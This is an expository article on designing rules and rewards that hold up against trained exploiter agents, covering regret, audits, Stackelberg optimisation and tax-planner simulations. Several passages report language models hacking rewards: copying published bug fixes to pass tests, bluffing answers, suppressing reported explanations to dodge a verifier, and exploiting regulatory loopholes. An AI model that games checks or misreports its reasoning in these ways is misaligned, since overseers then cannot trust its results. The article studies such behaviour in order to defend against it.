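# Training mechanisms against growing populations of exploiter agents

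## What does it mean to train a rule against agents that exploit it?

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it, assuming that everyone subject to them will act in their own interest. Auctions, tax schedules and voting systems are standard examples. Economists have mostly derived such rules by proof, from assumptions about how rational participants behave. A newer approach uses search: a designer writes a rule, trains software agents to get as much out of it as they can, studies what they did, changes the rule and trains them again. The designer keeps the agents that found abuses, and each new version of the rule has to withstand this whole growing population.

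### Rules and the agents that respond to them

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions into outcomes and payoffs. The designer, or leader, commits to the mechanism first. The other agents, called followers, see the rules and then choose how to act. A follower's best response is the behaviour that earns it the most under those rules, given what the other followers are doing. Game theorists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. The designer's problem has two levels, because comparing two mechanisms requires first working out how followers would respond to each.

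Suppose a seller wants an item to go to whoever values it most. Selling to the highest bidder achieves this if everyone bids what the item is worth to them, but if the winner pays its own bid, bidders have a reason to bid less. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 gains nothing by winning. If the best rival bid is 7, bidding just above 7 would have gained nearly 3. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, goes through what happens when the winner pays the second-highest bid instead. The bidder who bids 10 now wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. A bidder who values the item at only 5 could win by bidding 8, but would pay 7 and end up 2 worse off. Truthful bidding is best whatever the rivals do, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. Economists call such a rule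 incentive compatible.

Regret measures how far a rule falls short of this. For auctions, *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) defines it as the largest gain a bidder could get from any untruthful bid, with the other bids fixed. More generally, a mechanism's true regret is the most an agent could gain from any strategy that departs from the behaviour the designer intended. In the example above, regret is nearly 3 when the winner pays its own bid and 0 when the winner pays the second-highest bid.

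Usually nobody can check every strategy, so designers train or instruct agents, called exploiters, to profit from a mechanism in ways the designers did not intend. They then record the measured regret, which is the gain from the best exploit found so far. Apart from sampling error, this figure can only underestimate the true regret, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) reports that the standard gradient-based tests of learned auctions systematically underestimate it.

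### A reward function is a mechanism for one agent

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Garrido-Merchán treats writing a reward function as mechanism design with a single follower, where the designer commits to a reward and the behaviour that training produces is the follower's response. Reward hacking, where a program collects the reward without doing what the designer wanted, is then the expected response to a badly specified reward. He compares it to a contractor making the most of a badly written contract. In these terms, a reward is incentive-compatible if the program can't score higher by reward hacking than by doing what the designer wanted.

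*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits the contract comparison to a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, which treats a reward model as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't cover every situation. There is some disagreement about how well the comparison holds. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that reward design typically lacks the two classic problems of human contracting, agents hiding their traits or their actions. That seems right for a small simulated world where the designer can see everything. It fits an AI agent working on real software much less well, because the reward there often depends on a test result that doesn't show how the agent achieved it.

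*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, gives good examples of models exploiting a reward. During training, the models had to repair bugs in old versions of public software projects, and they earned the reward when the tests passed. Many of these bugs already had a published fix. On one task, the model installed a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair and read the fix from it. On others, it downloaded the corrected file or copied the whole up-to-date project. The designers wanted the model to work out a repair from the bug report, but they rewarded it for passing the tests, which a copied fix would also pass.

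### Three cheats and an audit

A toy example shows what can go wrong when a designer fixes such problems one at a time. An agent gets a reward of 1 if its work on a task passes an automatic check. Honest work takes 0.4 in effort, leaving a net reward of 0.6. Three cheats also pass the check with less effort: 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

The designer trains some exploiters, and they find cheat A, which earns 0.9. Honest work earns 0.6, so measured regret is 0.3. The designer blocks A and trains the exploiters again. They move to cheat B, which earns 0.8, so measured regret is 0.2. The designer then blocks B. Cheat C still works, but it needs a trick that these exploiters almost never find. After their other attempts fail, they settle on honest work as the best response, and measured regret falls to 0.

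Later, an agent finds C and earns 0.7, so true regret was 0.1 all along. C was a blind spot, an exploit that the search's exploiters are very unlikely to find. In the designer's records, regret falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0, and the records would be the same if C did not exist.

Suppose the designer blocks nothing and instead audits at random. The audit catches any cheat with probability q, and an agent caught cheating forfeits the payment. A cheat that costs c then earns 1 − c − q on average. The cheapest cheat, A, earns 0.9 − q, which is less than 0.6 when q exceeds 0.3.

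| Behaviour | Cost | Original rule | After blocking A and B | Audit with q = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheat A | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.55 |
| Cheat B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Cheat C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The audit makes C unprofitable even though the designer doesn't know about it. It does the same to any other undiscovered cheat that costs at least 0.1, and raising q above 0.4 would make even a cheat that costs nothing unprofitable. The designer no longer needs a complete list of cheats, only a lower bound on what a cheat costs, which is much easier to know.

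Economists have studied this kind of deterrence for decades. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who misreport their circumstances to claim a benefit. A false claim in this model earns the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. The toy audit has the same form, with a penalty equal to the payment. If the penalty were twice the payment, q would only need to exceed 0.15.

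*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models and points out a problem with it. The auditor in the paper's model is also a learning agent, which gains reward for catching errors and loses reward for every audit and every false alarm. Once the other agent behaves well, auditing only reduces the auditor's reward, so the auditor has a reason to stop, and the other agent can then gain by cheating again. The designer in the toy model avoids this by committing to q in advance, but that means continuing to run audits that hardly ever catch anyone, which may be hard to keep up in practice.

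### Patching an exploit and changing the structure

Blocking A is a patch because it removes one known exploit and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. The audit is a structural change because it alters how pay depends on behaviour, which makes a whole class of exploits unprofitable. Charging the second-highest bid is also a structural change, because bidders then gain nothing by misreporting their values, and nobody has to list the ways they could do it.

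A structural change still rests on an assumption, and the audit assumes that it "catches any cheat". If the auditors only look for traces of A and B, they catch C with probability 0, and C still earns 0.7. If they inspect half of all submissions and recognise half of the cheats they see, q is only 0.25 and A is profitable again. False alarms also raise the q that the audit needs, from above 0.3 to above 0.35 if it wrongly withholds payment from honest work 5% of the time.

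Who can influence the choice of what to audit also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that must report how much each part of its input affected its answer, under a verifier that can check only some of the parts. If the verifier checks the parts that the model reports as important, a model that reports that nothing mattered avoids all checks. That report earns a higher payoff than a truthful one, because checks are noisy and penalise even truthful reports a little. Choosing some of the checks independently of the report makes the payoff for truthful reporting higher than the payoff for reporting that nothing mattered. When told the payoffs explicitly, real language models switched almost deterministically between suppression and truth as the audit rule changed.

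In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to score well under simulated regulations, such as the rules for airline tickets or drug patents. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the rules. In five of these environments they ran this process for 100 rounds, and new loopholes were still accumulating at the end. They attribute this to patches that addressed the visible terms of the reward but left the underlying exploit in place. I wouldn't generalize this to all patching, since language models wrote the patches and careful human regulators might do better. Scores also peaked early in most of the environments, so the later loopholes seem to have been worth less.

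There is also a theoretical case for pessimism. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that an agent has limited effort, that its work has more dimensions of quality than the evaluation measures, and that the evaluation has some influence on its behaviour. They prove that such an agent will neglect the unmeasured dimensions, and conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no series of patches will end. The proof establishes this neglect, but not that every checker has an outright cheat like C or that closing one cheat opens another.

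Most real projects mix the two approaches. Before training, *MiMo-V2.6* cut its coding environments off from the network, which blocks every method of downloading a fix. The developers then had a dedicated "hack agent" attack the environments, closed the leaks it found, and repeated this until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. They were then in the same position as the toy designer after blocking B, and they warn that the model may discover shortcuts during training that the screening missed. So they kept auditing its work and set the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout, which is somewhat reassuring, but that figure excludes any hacks the auditors failed to recognise.

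*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also starts with structure. It first sets up grading in a separate environment, so that an attack has to go through the agent's submitted output or exploit how the grader checks it. It then alternates attacks and repairs. This order makes sense to me because it leaves the exploiters a smaller space to search.

### Which agents will face the rule?

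In the toy example, the designer's arithmetic was correct, but the exploiters were the weak point. The central question about this approach is therefore whether the exploiters that a search can train represent the agents that will later face the rule. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) criticize AI developers for measuring progress against fixed tests and frozen reward models, which never adapt to the system under test as people, institutions and other AI systems do. A population of exploiters is an attempt to supply some of that adaptation in advance, but it contains only agents that the designer can train today.

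Even current agents differ a lot. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine of them and found that an agent that rarely cheats on one kind of task may cheat often on another. Changing one sentence in the instructions for a chess task made cheating fall sharply. A designer who tested a rule with only one of these agents could easily misjudge the rest.

Future agents may differ from a search's exploiters in ability or in information. C might take twenty correct steps in a row, when today's exploiters fail after ten, or it might be obvious to anyone who has read the check's source code. The information gap is easier to close, because a designer can give the exploiters the code but can't give them ability in the same way. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives its attacking agent the code and reports that the agent then finds exploits that blind probing misses.

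The remaining, less obvious difference is in how agents learn. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. In the problems of interest, the conclusion does not follow. The model could say so and attach a certificate, which earned a reward only if a checker accepted it, or it could bluff that the conclusion follows, which always earned a smaller reward. In one experiment, the checker accepted 66% of the model's certificates at the start, so honest answers earned 92% as much reward on average as bluffs. Training under this reward reduced the share of honest answers to between 4% and 15%, and it was still at most 47% after 160 steps.

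The same model did much better after a preliminary phase that rewarded only valid proofs and certificates. When it was then trained under the original reward, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. By then the checker was accepting 77% of its certificates, and at that rate honesty earns about 7% more reward than bluffing. So the model could do better than bluffing, but training it directly under the original reward did not get it there in the time allowed. Part of the difference is that the preliminary phase made the model better at certificates, but that improvement itself came from the order of training. A designer who had only run the direct version would have concluded that the reward leads to bluffing. It would be worse to conclude that a rule is safe because the training agents happened to learn honesty, and then use it with agents that learn differently.

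## How is a mechanism optimised against agents that best-respond to it?

The designer of the toy audit had one number to choose, the audit probability q, and could work out by hand what an agent would do at each value. Few real mechanisms allow that, but their designers face a problem of the same form. Let V(m, r) be the designer's value when it commits to mechanism m and the followers respond with behaviour r, and let BR(m) be the set of best responses to m. The designer has to

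maximise V(m, r) over m, with r in BR(m).

Computer scientists call this a bilevel problem because the condition "r in BR(m)" contains a second optimisation, which the followers carry out. A tiny change in m can make the followers switch to completely different behaviour.

The audit becomes a problem of this kind once audits cost something. Suppose, leaving aside the agent's pay, that honest work is worth 1 to the designer, a cheat is worth nothing, and each audit costs 0.5. The designer then gets 1 − 0.5q from an honest agent and −0.5q from a cheating one. The agent still works honestly when q is above 0.3. The designer wants the lowest q that deters cheating, which seems to be 0.3.

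### Ties

At exactly 0.3, honest work and cheat A both earn the agent 0.6, so both are best responses. The designer gets 0.85 if the agent works honestly and −0.15 if it uses cheat A. Under the optimistic convention, the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour, so the designer chooses m to maximise the highest V(m, r) over r in BR(m). Under the pessimistic convention, the agent breaks ties against the designer, so the designer chooses m to maximise the lowest V(m, r) over the same set.

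The optimistic solution is an audit probability of q = 0.3, with a value of 0.85. The pessimistic problem has no solution, because the designer always does a little better by lowering q towards 0.3, but at 0.3 itself the agent cheats. For example, q = 0.31 gives 0.845 and q = 0.301 gives 0.8495. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves that, in the class of games it studies, an optimistic solution always exists but a pessimistic one may not. The paper adds that existence alone doesn't justify assuming that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour.

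A better reason comes from von Stengel and Zamir, who showed in 2004 that in almost all finite games the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value even when ties go against it. In the example, it sets q to 0.301. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, examine what this result leaves out. They draw both players' payoffs at random from a continuous distribution and prove that, with probability one, the leader's best commitment is either a single fixed action with a unique best response, or a randomised one that is unstable. Unstable here means that the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. Auditing with a probability between 0 and 1 is a randomised commitment, so the tie in the example is not a freak result. The designer lowers q until the agent is only just deterred, which means that the optimisation itself leads to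 the tie. (Ties are harmless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, because a follower that is indifferent then leaves the leader indifferent too.)

This matters for safety because an optimistic design assumes that a potential exploiter will break ties in the designer's favour. Raising the audit probability to 0.301 doesn't help much either, because cheating is then worse than honest work by only 0.001, and an agent that learns slightly imperfectly could easily settle on it. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) have the leader plan for the worst response among all those that earn the follower within δ of its best payoff. With δ = 0.05, the audit probability has to rise to 0.35, and the designer's value falls from 0.85 to 0.825. They prove that, under a minor technical condition, the leader's loss is at most proportional to δ when δ is small.

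The designer seems to give up little for this protection, but the robust version is much harder to compute. Efficient algorithms exist for the optimistic problem in finite two-player games, whereas Gan and colleagues prove that closely approximating the robust solution is NP-hard. For games that unfold over many steps, *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) notes that pessimistic tie-breaking turns the leader's task into a harder max-min problem. Much of the work on incentive design therefore assumes that agents break ties in the designer's favour, so its results are best read as upper limits on what a designer would get from hostile agents.

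### Putting the followers' learning inside the designer's environment

When no formula for BR(m) exists, the designer needs a procedure that produces the agents' responses. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) build the designer's whole learning problem around such a procedure. The designer, as leader, commits to a policy that assigns an action to each sequence of observations the leader might have made so far. A seller's policy, for example, might specify which buyer to approach next and at what price.

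The response oracle takes this policy and returns behaviour for the followers. It can be a reinforcement learner, an equilibrium solver or something cruder, and its output does not have to be an equilibrium. The main requirement is that it learns about the leader's policy only through queries, each of which gives a history and returns the action the leader would take. In the simplest example, a follower has a list of K candidate behaviours, tries each one in a game of T steps and keeps the highest-scoring one. This takes at most K × T queries. If two candidates tie, the follower keeps whichever came first on the list, so neither convention applies.

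They then treat the oracle as part of the leader's environment. The result is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard form of a learning problem for one agent that sees only part of what is going on. Each episode has two phases:

1. In the response phase, the oracle starts afresh and sends its queries, the leader answers them, and the followers adapt to the answers. The leader receives no reward.
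2. In the reward phase, the followers' behaviour stays fixed, the game starts again from the beginning, and the leader plays it and collects its reward.

The leader must also behave identically in both phases. Its action may depend on the game history, but not on earlier queries or on which phase it is in. To show why, the paper drops this restriction in a five-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Leaders that could see the phase answered queries as if they would reward cooperation, then defected throughout the real game. They all earned 0 per round, the highest payoff available, while leaders that could not see the phase earned −0.8. The higher score does not predict real performance, because those followers were responding to a policy that the leader never played. The leak can be hard to spot, and Gerstgrasser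 and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, warn that a step counter in the leader's observations is enough for a neural network to tell queries from play.

Under this restriction, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their main result (Theorem 5.1), that an optimal policy in the constructed problem is an optimal commitment for the leader. The same policy answers the queries and plays the game, so the oracle returns exactly the followers that this policy would produce. The reward phase is a new game against those followers, and the response phase adds nothing to the score. Every policy therefore has the same expected return in the constructed problem as it would as a real commitment, so the same policies are optimal in both.

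The theorem covers only the response procedure that the designer specified. If the follower's list of options contains only honest work, cheat A and cheat B, the theorem holds even though cheat C still works. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimal policy. The leaders are trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and this step is supported by experiments but has no theoretical guarantee.

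Withholding reward during the response phase also matters. In another small experiment, a leader and a follower had to choose the same option. The leader preferred option A, but the follower gained so little from A that it was slow to learn to go along. When the leader's score counted only play after the follower had adapted, all 25 trained leaders reached the outcome they preferred. When the score also counted play during the adaptation, 5 of 25 did, and none did once mismatches carried a penalty. The paper notes that a designer may have good reason to count the transition, for example when the followers are people who have to live through it. That is a different problem, though, and the best rule for it may differ.

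### Actions that earn nothing

Proposition 5.1 in the same paper shows that skipping the response phase when updating the leader's policy can push the policy in the wrong direction, even though none of the phase's many steps gives a reward. A very small game is enough to show this.

The leader plays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The follower queries the leader once, sees a sampled action X, and copies it. The leader then draws a fresh action A with the same p and receives a reward of 2X − A, so it gains 2 if the follower plays 1 and loses 1 if it plays 1 itself. Its expected reward is 2p − p = p, which is highest at p = 1.

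Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it tends to come with high rewards. If the update uses only the reward phase, the expected gradient with respect to p is −1, because the follower has already chosen by then and playing 1 only lowers the leader's reward by 1. Including the leader's answer to the query adds +2, because that answer determines what the follower does, so the total is +1, the correct gradient. Starting from p = 0.5, leaders trained with the full update reached an average p of 0.989 after 1,000 updates, while those trained on the reward phase alone fell to 0.011.

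Gerstgrasser and Parkes had earlier proved a related failure for leaders whose followers switch to a best response instantly, with no response phase. They use a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the leader's best policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the follower's last move. The follower always cooperates against tit-for-tat, so the leader never practises answering a defection while playing it. The leader sees defections only while playing some other policy, and then the follower defects regardless. In those rounds, the leader loses 2 if it answers with cooperation and 3 if it answers with defection. All of its experience therefore favours not retaliating, and two standard learning methods (tabular Q-learning and policy gradient) both move away from the best policy.

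This is a general problem for rules that work by deterrence. A successful threat is rarely carried out, so ordinary play shows the designer only the threat's drawbacks. Agarwal and colleagues' auditor, which had a reason to stop auditing once the other agent behaved, faced the same one-sided evidence. A response phase supplies evidence of the threat's benefit, because the oracle has to query the leader's response to a defection, and that response then gets credit for the cooperation that follows. Evolutionary search also avoids the problem, since it scores each policy as a whole instead of assigning credit to individual actions.

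### Selling one item with two labels

The paper's main test on a mechanism in the economist's sense is the sale of one item to two buyers, where the seller can't see how much each buyer values the item. The goal is to maximise social welfare, which here means the item's value to whoever receives it, without counting payments.

Buyer 1 values the item at 0.2 with probability 0.8 and at 1 otherwise. Buyer 2 values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. In the simplest mechanism, the seller visits the buyers one at a time and makes each a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The best version offers the item to Buyer 2 for 0.2 and, if Buyer 2 refuses, gives it to Buyer 1 for free.

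| Buyer 1's value | Buyer 2's value | Probability | Welfare without messages | Highest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Expected | | | 0.380 | 0.440 |

The mechanism fails only in the fourth case, where Buyer 2 takes an item that Buyer 1 values far more. Approaching Buyer 1 first at a high price would fix that case, but the item would then go unsold when both values are low, and expected welfare would drop to 0.36.

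Now each buyer first sends one of two labels, L for low or H for high. If Buyer 2 says L, the seller offers the item to Buyer 1 for free. If Buyer 2 says H and Buyer 1 says L, the seller offers it to Buyer 2 for 0.2. If both say H, the seller offers it to Buyer 1 for 0.4. If the buyer offered the item refuses, the other can have it for free. If both buyers send truthful labels, the item always goes to the buyer who values it most, and expected welfare is 0.440.

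Truthful labelling is an equilibrium because neither buyer can earn more by lying. A high-value Buyer 1 earns 0.80 on average by saying H and 0.50 by saying L. A high-value Buyer 2 earns 0.16 by saying H and nothing by saying L. A low-value Buyer 1 earns 0.10 with either label, and a low-value Buyer 2 earns nothing with either.

Those two ties reduce welfare only if both low-value buyers say H. Buyer 1 then refuses to pay 0.4, Buyer 2 has no use for the item even for free, and it goes unsold. If only one of them says H, the item still goes to the right buyer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues accept a response from their simulated buyers once no buyer could gain more than 0.05 by switching to a fixed alternative label. Suppose the low-value Buyer 1 always says H and the low-value Buyer 2 says H half the time. The most any buyer could then gain by switching is exactly 0.05, so this response would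 meet that standard, and welfare would be 0.40. A designer therefore could not guarantee welfare of 0.440 for this mechanism against every response within that tolerance.

In the experiment, the buyers chose labels by multiplicative weights, a learning rule that gradually shifts probability towards labels that would have earned more. The seller's policy learned alongside them for 10,000 episodes. Further experiments kept the two labels but gave each buyer three to six equally likely values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each version was run 25 times, and the exact welfare of the current mechanism was computed at regular intervals. A run is counted as efficient below if the seller's mechanism reached the highest possible welfare.

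| Possible values per buyer | Best welfare without messages | Mean of each run's best welfare with messages | Highest possible welfare | Efficient runs, at their best | Efficient runs, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3800 | 0.4400 | 0.4400 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.6667 | 0.7222 | 0.7222 | 100% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.6667 | 0.7058 | 0.7083 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.6500 | 0.6896 | 0.7000 | 20% | 0% |
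| 6 | 0.6500 | 0.6838 | 0.6944 | 0% | 0% |

Every run beat the best mechanism without messages. The welfare figures are exact, so a designer could legitimately keep the best version from each run. But the search got noticeably worse on problems far smaller than real ones. With five possible values, a fifth of the runs found an efficient mechanism, so one exists and the other runs missed it. With six, no run found one, and it's unclear whether training failed or two labels are too few.

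Responses are also unusually easy to check in this setting because buyers have only two labels to choose from. Each buyer's gain from switching could be calculated exactly, so for this choice the measured regret is the true regret. Such exact calculation is no longer possible once followers have long sequences of actions to choose from.

### Differentiating through the followers' optimum

Another approach is to calculate how the followers' best response would change if the rule changed slightly. By the chain rule, the designer's gradient has two parts:

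dV/dm = ∂V/∂m + (∂V/∂r) × (dr/dm)

The first part is the rule's direct effect, and the second is its effect through the followers. In the audit example, the direct effect of raising q is −0.5, the cost of auditing. The agent's best response changes only at q = 0.3, where it jumps, so the second part is zero everywhere else. A designer that followed this gradient from q = 0.5 would keep cutting audits past 0.3, all the way to zero.

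*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) removes the jump by giving followers a small bonus for acting randomly. With a bonus of weight λ, the follower chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is what the action earns in the long run. The best response is then unique and changes smoothly with the rule.

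With λ = 0.05 and q = 0.35, the toy agent works honestly about 70% of the time. Raising q by 0.01 adds roughly 4 percentage points, which is worth far more than the extra audits cost, so the gradient points towards more auditing. The designer ends up at q ≈ 0.49, compared with about 0.35 when λ = 0.01. Smoothing therefore changes the problem. In this case it makes the designer more cautious, because the agent it plans for sometimes cheats even when honest work has the higher payoff. A smaller λ stays closer to the original problem, but the gradient through the agent's response then nearly vanishes except close to the jump, leaving only the cost of auditing.

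The result also depends on where the search starts. With λ = 0.05, if the designer starts with q below about 0.12, agents respond so little to audits that the gradient points towards a lower q, and the search ends with no audits. This is why guarantees for these methods usually cover only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes to the rule no longer help. Thoma and colleagues prove that their method converges to one, with the expected squared gradient shrinking in proportion to 1/√T after T updates. Halving the size of the remaining gradient therefore takes about 16 times as many updates.

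With this method, the designer estimates the gradient from samples of the followers' behaviour and doesn't need to know which learning algorithm they use. But the designer must know how its choices affect the followers' rewards and the way their environment changes. The method also assumes that each follower faces a separate decision problem, so it doesn't cover bidders who respond to one another's bids.

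For anyone worried about exploits, the most demanding assumption is that the followers' behaviour is close to the true optimum of the smoothed problem. Thoma and colleagues prove that several standard algorithms achieve this, given enough steps. The assumption is reasonable for a small problem that an algorithm can explore completely. In a large problem, it amounts to assuming that the followers have missed no profitable strategy. If they have never found cheat C, the gradient contains no information about it.

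Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a leader who offers side payments to followers who each solve their own problem and may have several optimal policies. The usual method inverts a large matrix of second derivatives at every step. Wei, Han and Fu avoid this by letting the leader choose the payments and the followers' policies together, under the constraint that the policies earn the followers as much as their best responses would. They prove convergence to a stationary point of this problem. Because the leader chooses the followers' policies, it also decides which policy a follower uses when several are optimal. The authors acknowledge this and leave the pessimistic version to future work.

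One of their examples shows how much the leader's result can depend on how followers break ties. Two followers each prefer a different goal. A payment of 1 makes the first indifferent to switching, and the second needs 2. The leader earns 5 if one switches and 6 if both do, minus the payments. There are four stationary points: paying nobody (worth 0), paying only the first follower (4), paying only the second (3) and paying both (3). The leader does best by paying the first follower exactly 1, but if that follower then breaks the tie by not switching, the leader gets −1 instead of 4.

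The starting point mattered just as much in their larger experiment, where a leader pays two robots on a grid to stop at their less preferred goals. With the same initial payments but three starting policies, the algorithm settled at leader objective values of 0.07, 8.94 and 1.75. In each case the robots were responding almost optimally to the final payments. A poor result from such a search is therefore weak evidence that no good mechanism exists.

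### Followers trained in advance

The most obvious drawback is having to compute a new response for every candidate mechanism. In a pricing-platform experiment in *Stackelberg POMDP*, each of 10,000 candidate rules required two complete runs of seller learning. Letting followers keep what they learned under the previous candidate saves time, but when Gerstgrasser and Parkes tried this in a simple coordination game, the leader could get stuck at the outcome the follower preferred, because neither side had a reason to switch first.

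One solution is to train a single follower, called a meta-follower, in advance to respond to many different mechanisms. In this first stage, the follower faces a new, randomly chosen leader policy in each episode and receives a short description of it, made up of the leader's answers to a fixed set of queries. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the queries cover the leader's opening move and its responses to cooperation and defection. In the second stage, the follower stops learning and the leader trains against it. The follower can then respond to each new leader policy after a handful of queries instead of a full training run.

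On 12 repeated two-player games, this approach came close to the best possible leader reward after about 50,000 steps of play, including the follower's training. An earlier method based on evolutionary search reached similar rewards after 1.28 billion steps, but its paper reports only the final result, so the real difference may be somewhat smaller. A method that retrained a Q-learning follower for each candidate needed at least 500,000 steps, and on most of the harder games was still well short of the optimum after 2 million.

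Gerstgrasser and colleagues later used meta-followers in a version of the video game *Space Invaders* in which two players trade ammunition. Relearning the game for every candidate price policy would have been too slow. The trained buyer bought all five available bullets at prices up to 0.5 and none at a price of 1. The seller was harder to train. In early runs with a standard network, its prices did not vary reliably with what the buyer had committed to pay, so the researchers had to design a special network for it. If they had not checked this, they would have optimised the buyer's commitment against a seller that mostly did not respond to it. So far the method handles only one follower at a time.

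A meta-follower can go wrong in two ways that retraining would avoid. First, its queries may miss the part of the rule that matters. If two mechanisms give the same answers to every query, the meta-follower responds to both in the same way, even if one contains a loophole. The answers to three queries fully describe a leader in the prisoner's dilemma, but no short list of queries could do that for a tax code or an automatic grader.

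The second is that it has learned to respond only to the kinds of mechanism it met in training. In the three-cheat example, suppose that every training rule leaves cheat A or cheat B open. Both earn more than cheat C, so C is never the best response and training doesn't teach the meta-follower to use it. If the designer later blocks A and B, the meta-follower may well fall back on honest work, and the rule will look secure even though C is still open. Optimisation makes this worse, because a designer searching for high scores will tend to pick mechanisms whose scores are inflated by the meta-follower's mistakes. Theorem 5.1 still applies, but it certifies only the best rule against a follower that makes those mistakes.

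After training, Gerstgrasser and Parkes check that the follower is best-responding by fixing the leader's policy and training the follower against it for another 50 rounds. If the follower improves, its earlier response was not a best response. It improved only in the experiments designed to fail. The check takes little compute because it runs once, on the finished mechanism, and it should detect a meta-follower that is merely out of date. It is much less likely to detect an exploit that the follower's learning algorithm would also miss when training from scratch.

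## What changes when designer and agents learn at the same time?

Retraining the followers for every candidate rule takes a lot of computation. In the pricing-platform experiment of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the market had just two sellers and 15 possible prices. Each run of seller learning normally continued until neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, so the whole search took at least two billion rounds of pricing.

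Simultaneous training avoids this by letting the designer and the followers learn from the same simulated play. Both sides update after each batch of play, so the whole search takes about as much compute as one long training run. The drawback is that the followers' rewards change whenever the rule does, and the designer's score changes whenever the followers learn something. Each candidate rule's score also comes from followers that have only partly adapted to it.

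In the toy audit, simultaneous training can lead the designer to abolish audits, as ignoring the agent's response did earlier. Suppose the designer adjusts the audit probability q while the agent learns, and the agent sees only its pay, not q. The agent's behaviour is fixed within each batch, so lowering q slightly saves money and changes nothing else in that batch. Once q is below 0.3, the agent drifts towards cheating, but audits cost the same whether or not it cheats, so the designer keeps cutting them.

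To avoid this, the designer's score has to include the agents' reaction. One way is to show the agents the current rule and give them practice with many different rules, so that they react as soon as it changes. Another is to calculate how changing the rule would alter what the agents learn next.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the best-known example of simultaneous training, uses the first method to train a tax planner together with the agents it taxes. In its simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, four or ten agents on a grid collect wood and stone, trade them in an auction, and build houses from one unit of each. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill, and every action requires labour. An agent's utility rises with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and falls with its labour.

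Each simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each year, and all agents receive an equal share of the revenue at the end of the year. The planner can observe what agents own and trade but not how skilled they are. Its goal is to raise either the agents' average utility, with more weight on low earners, or total income multiplied by an equality score, which is 1 when all agents have the same amount of money and 0 when one agent has it all.

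The agents see the current tax rates, which makes them similar to the meta-followers described earlier: with enough practice, they can change how they work as soon as the rates change. Most of the training schedule exists to give them that practice:

1. For 50 million steps the agents learned without taxes, while the cost of labour rose gradually. At full cost from the start, they could have learned to do nothing, because many actions cost labour and few bring in money.
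2. The planner then began to set taxes, under a cap that rose over time. A bonus for random choices kept its rates erratic at first, so the agents met many different tax schedules.
3. The bonus shrank, and after roughly 30 million steps of taxation the planner began to optimise in earnest. Both sides kept learning until the taxed phase reached a billion steps.

Even in the final stage, the planner received only 4 updates for every 40 agent updates. When the random stage was too short, the planner failed to improve, partly because badly adapted agents distorted its score. In an earlier version of the paper, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) explain that the instability comes from the two-level problem and depends on how close the agents stay to their best responses during learning.

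The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the optimal tax rates for an economy where everyone makes a single decision about how much to work. In an economy of that kind, the planner learned almost the same rates as the formula. In Gather-Trade-Build it did better:

| Gain over the Saez tax (Open-Quadrant map) | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average utility | 8% | 2% |
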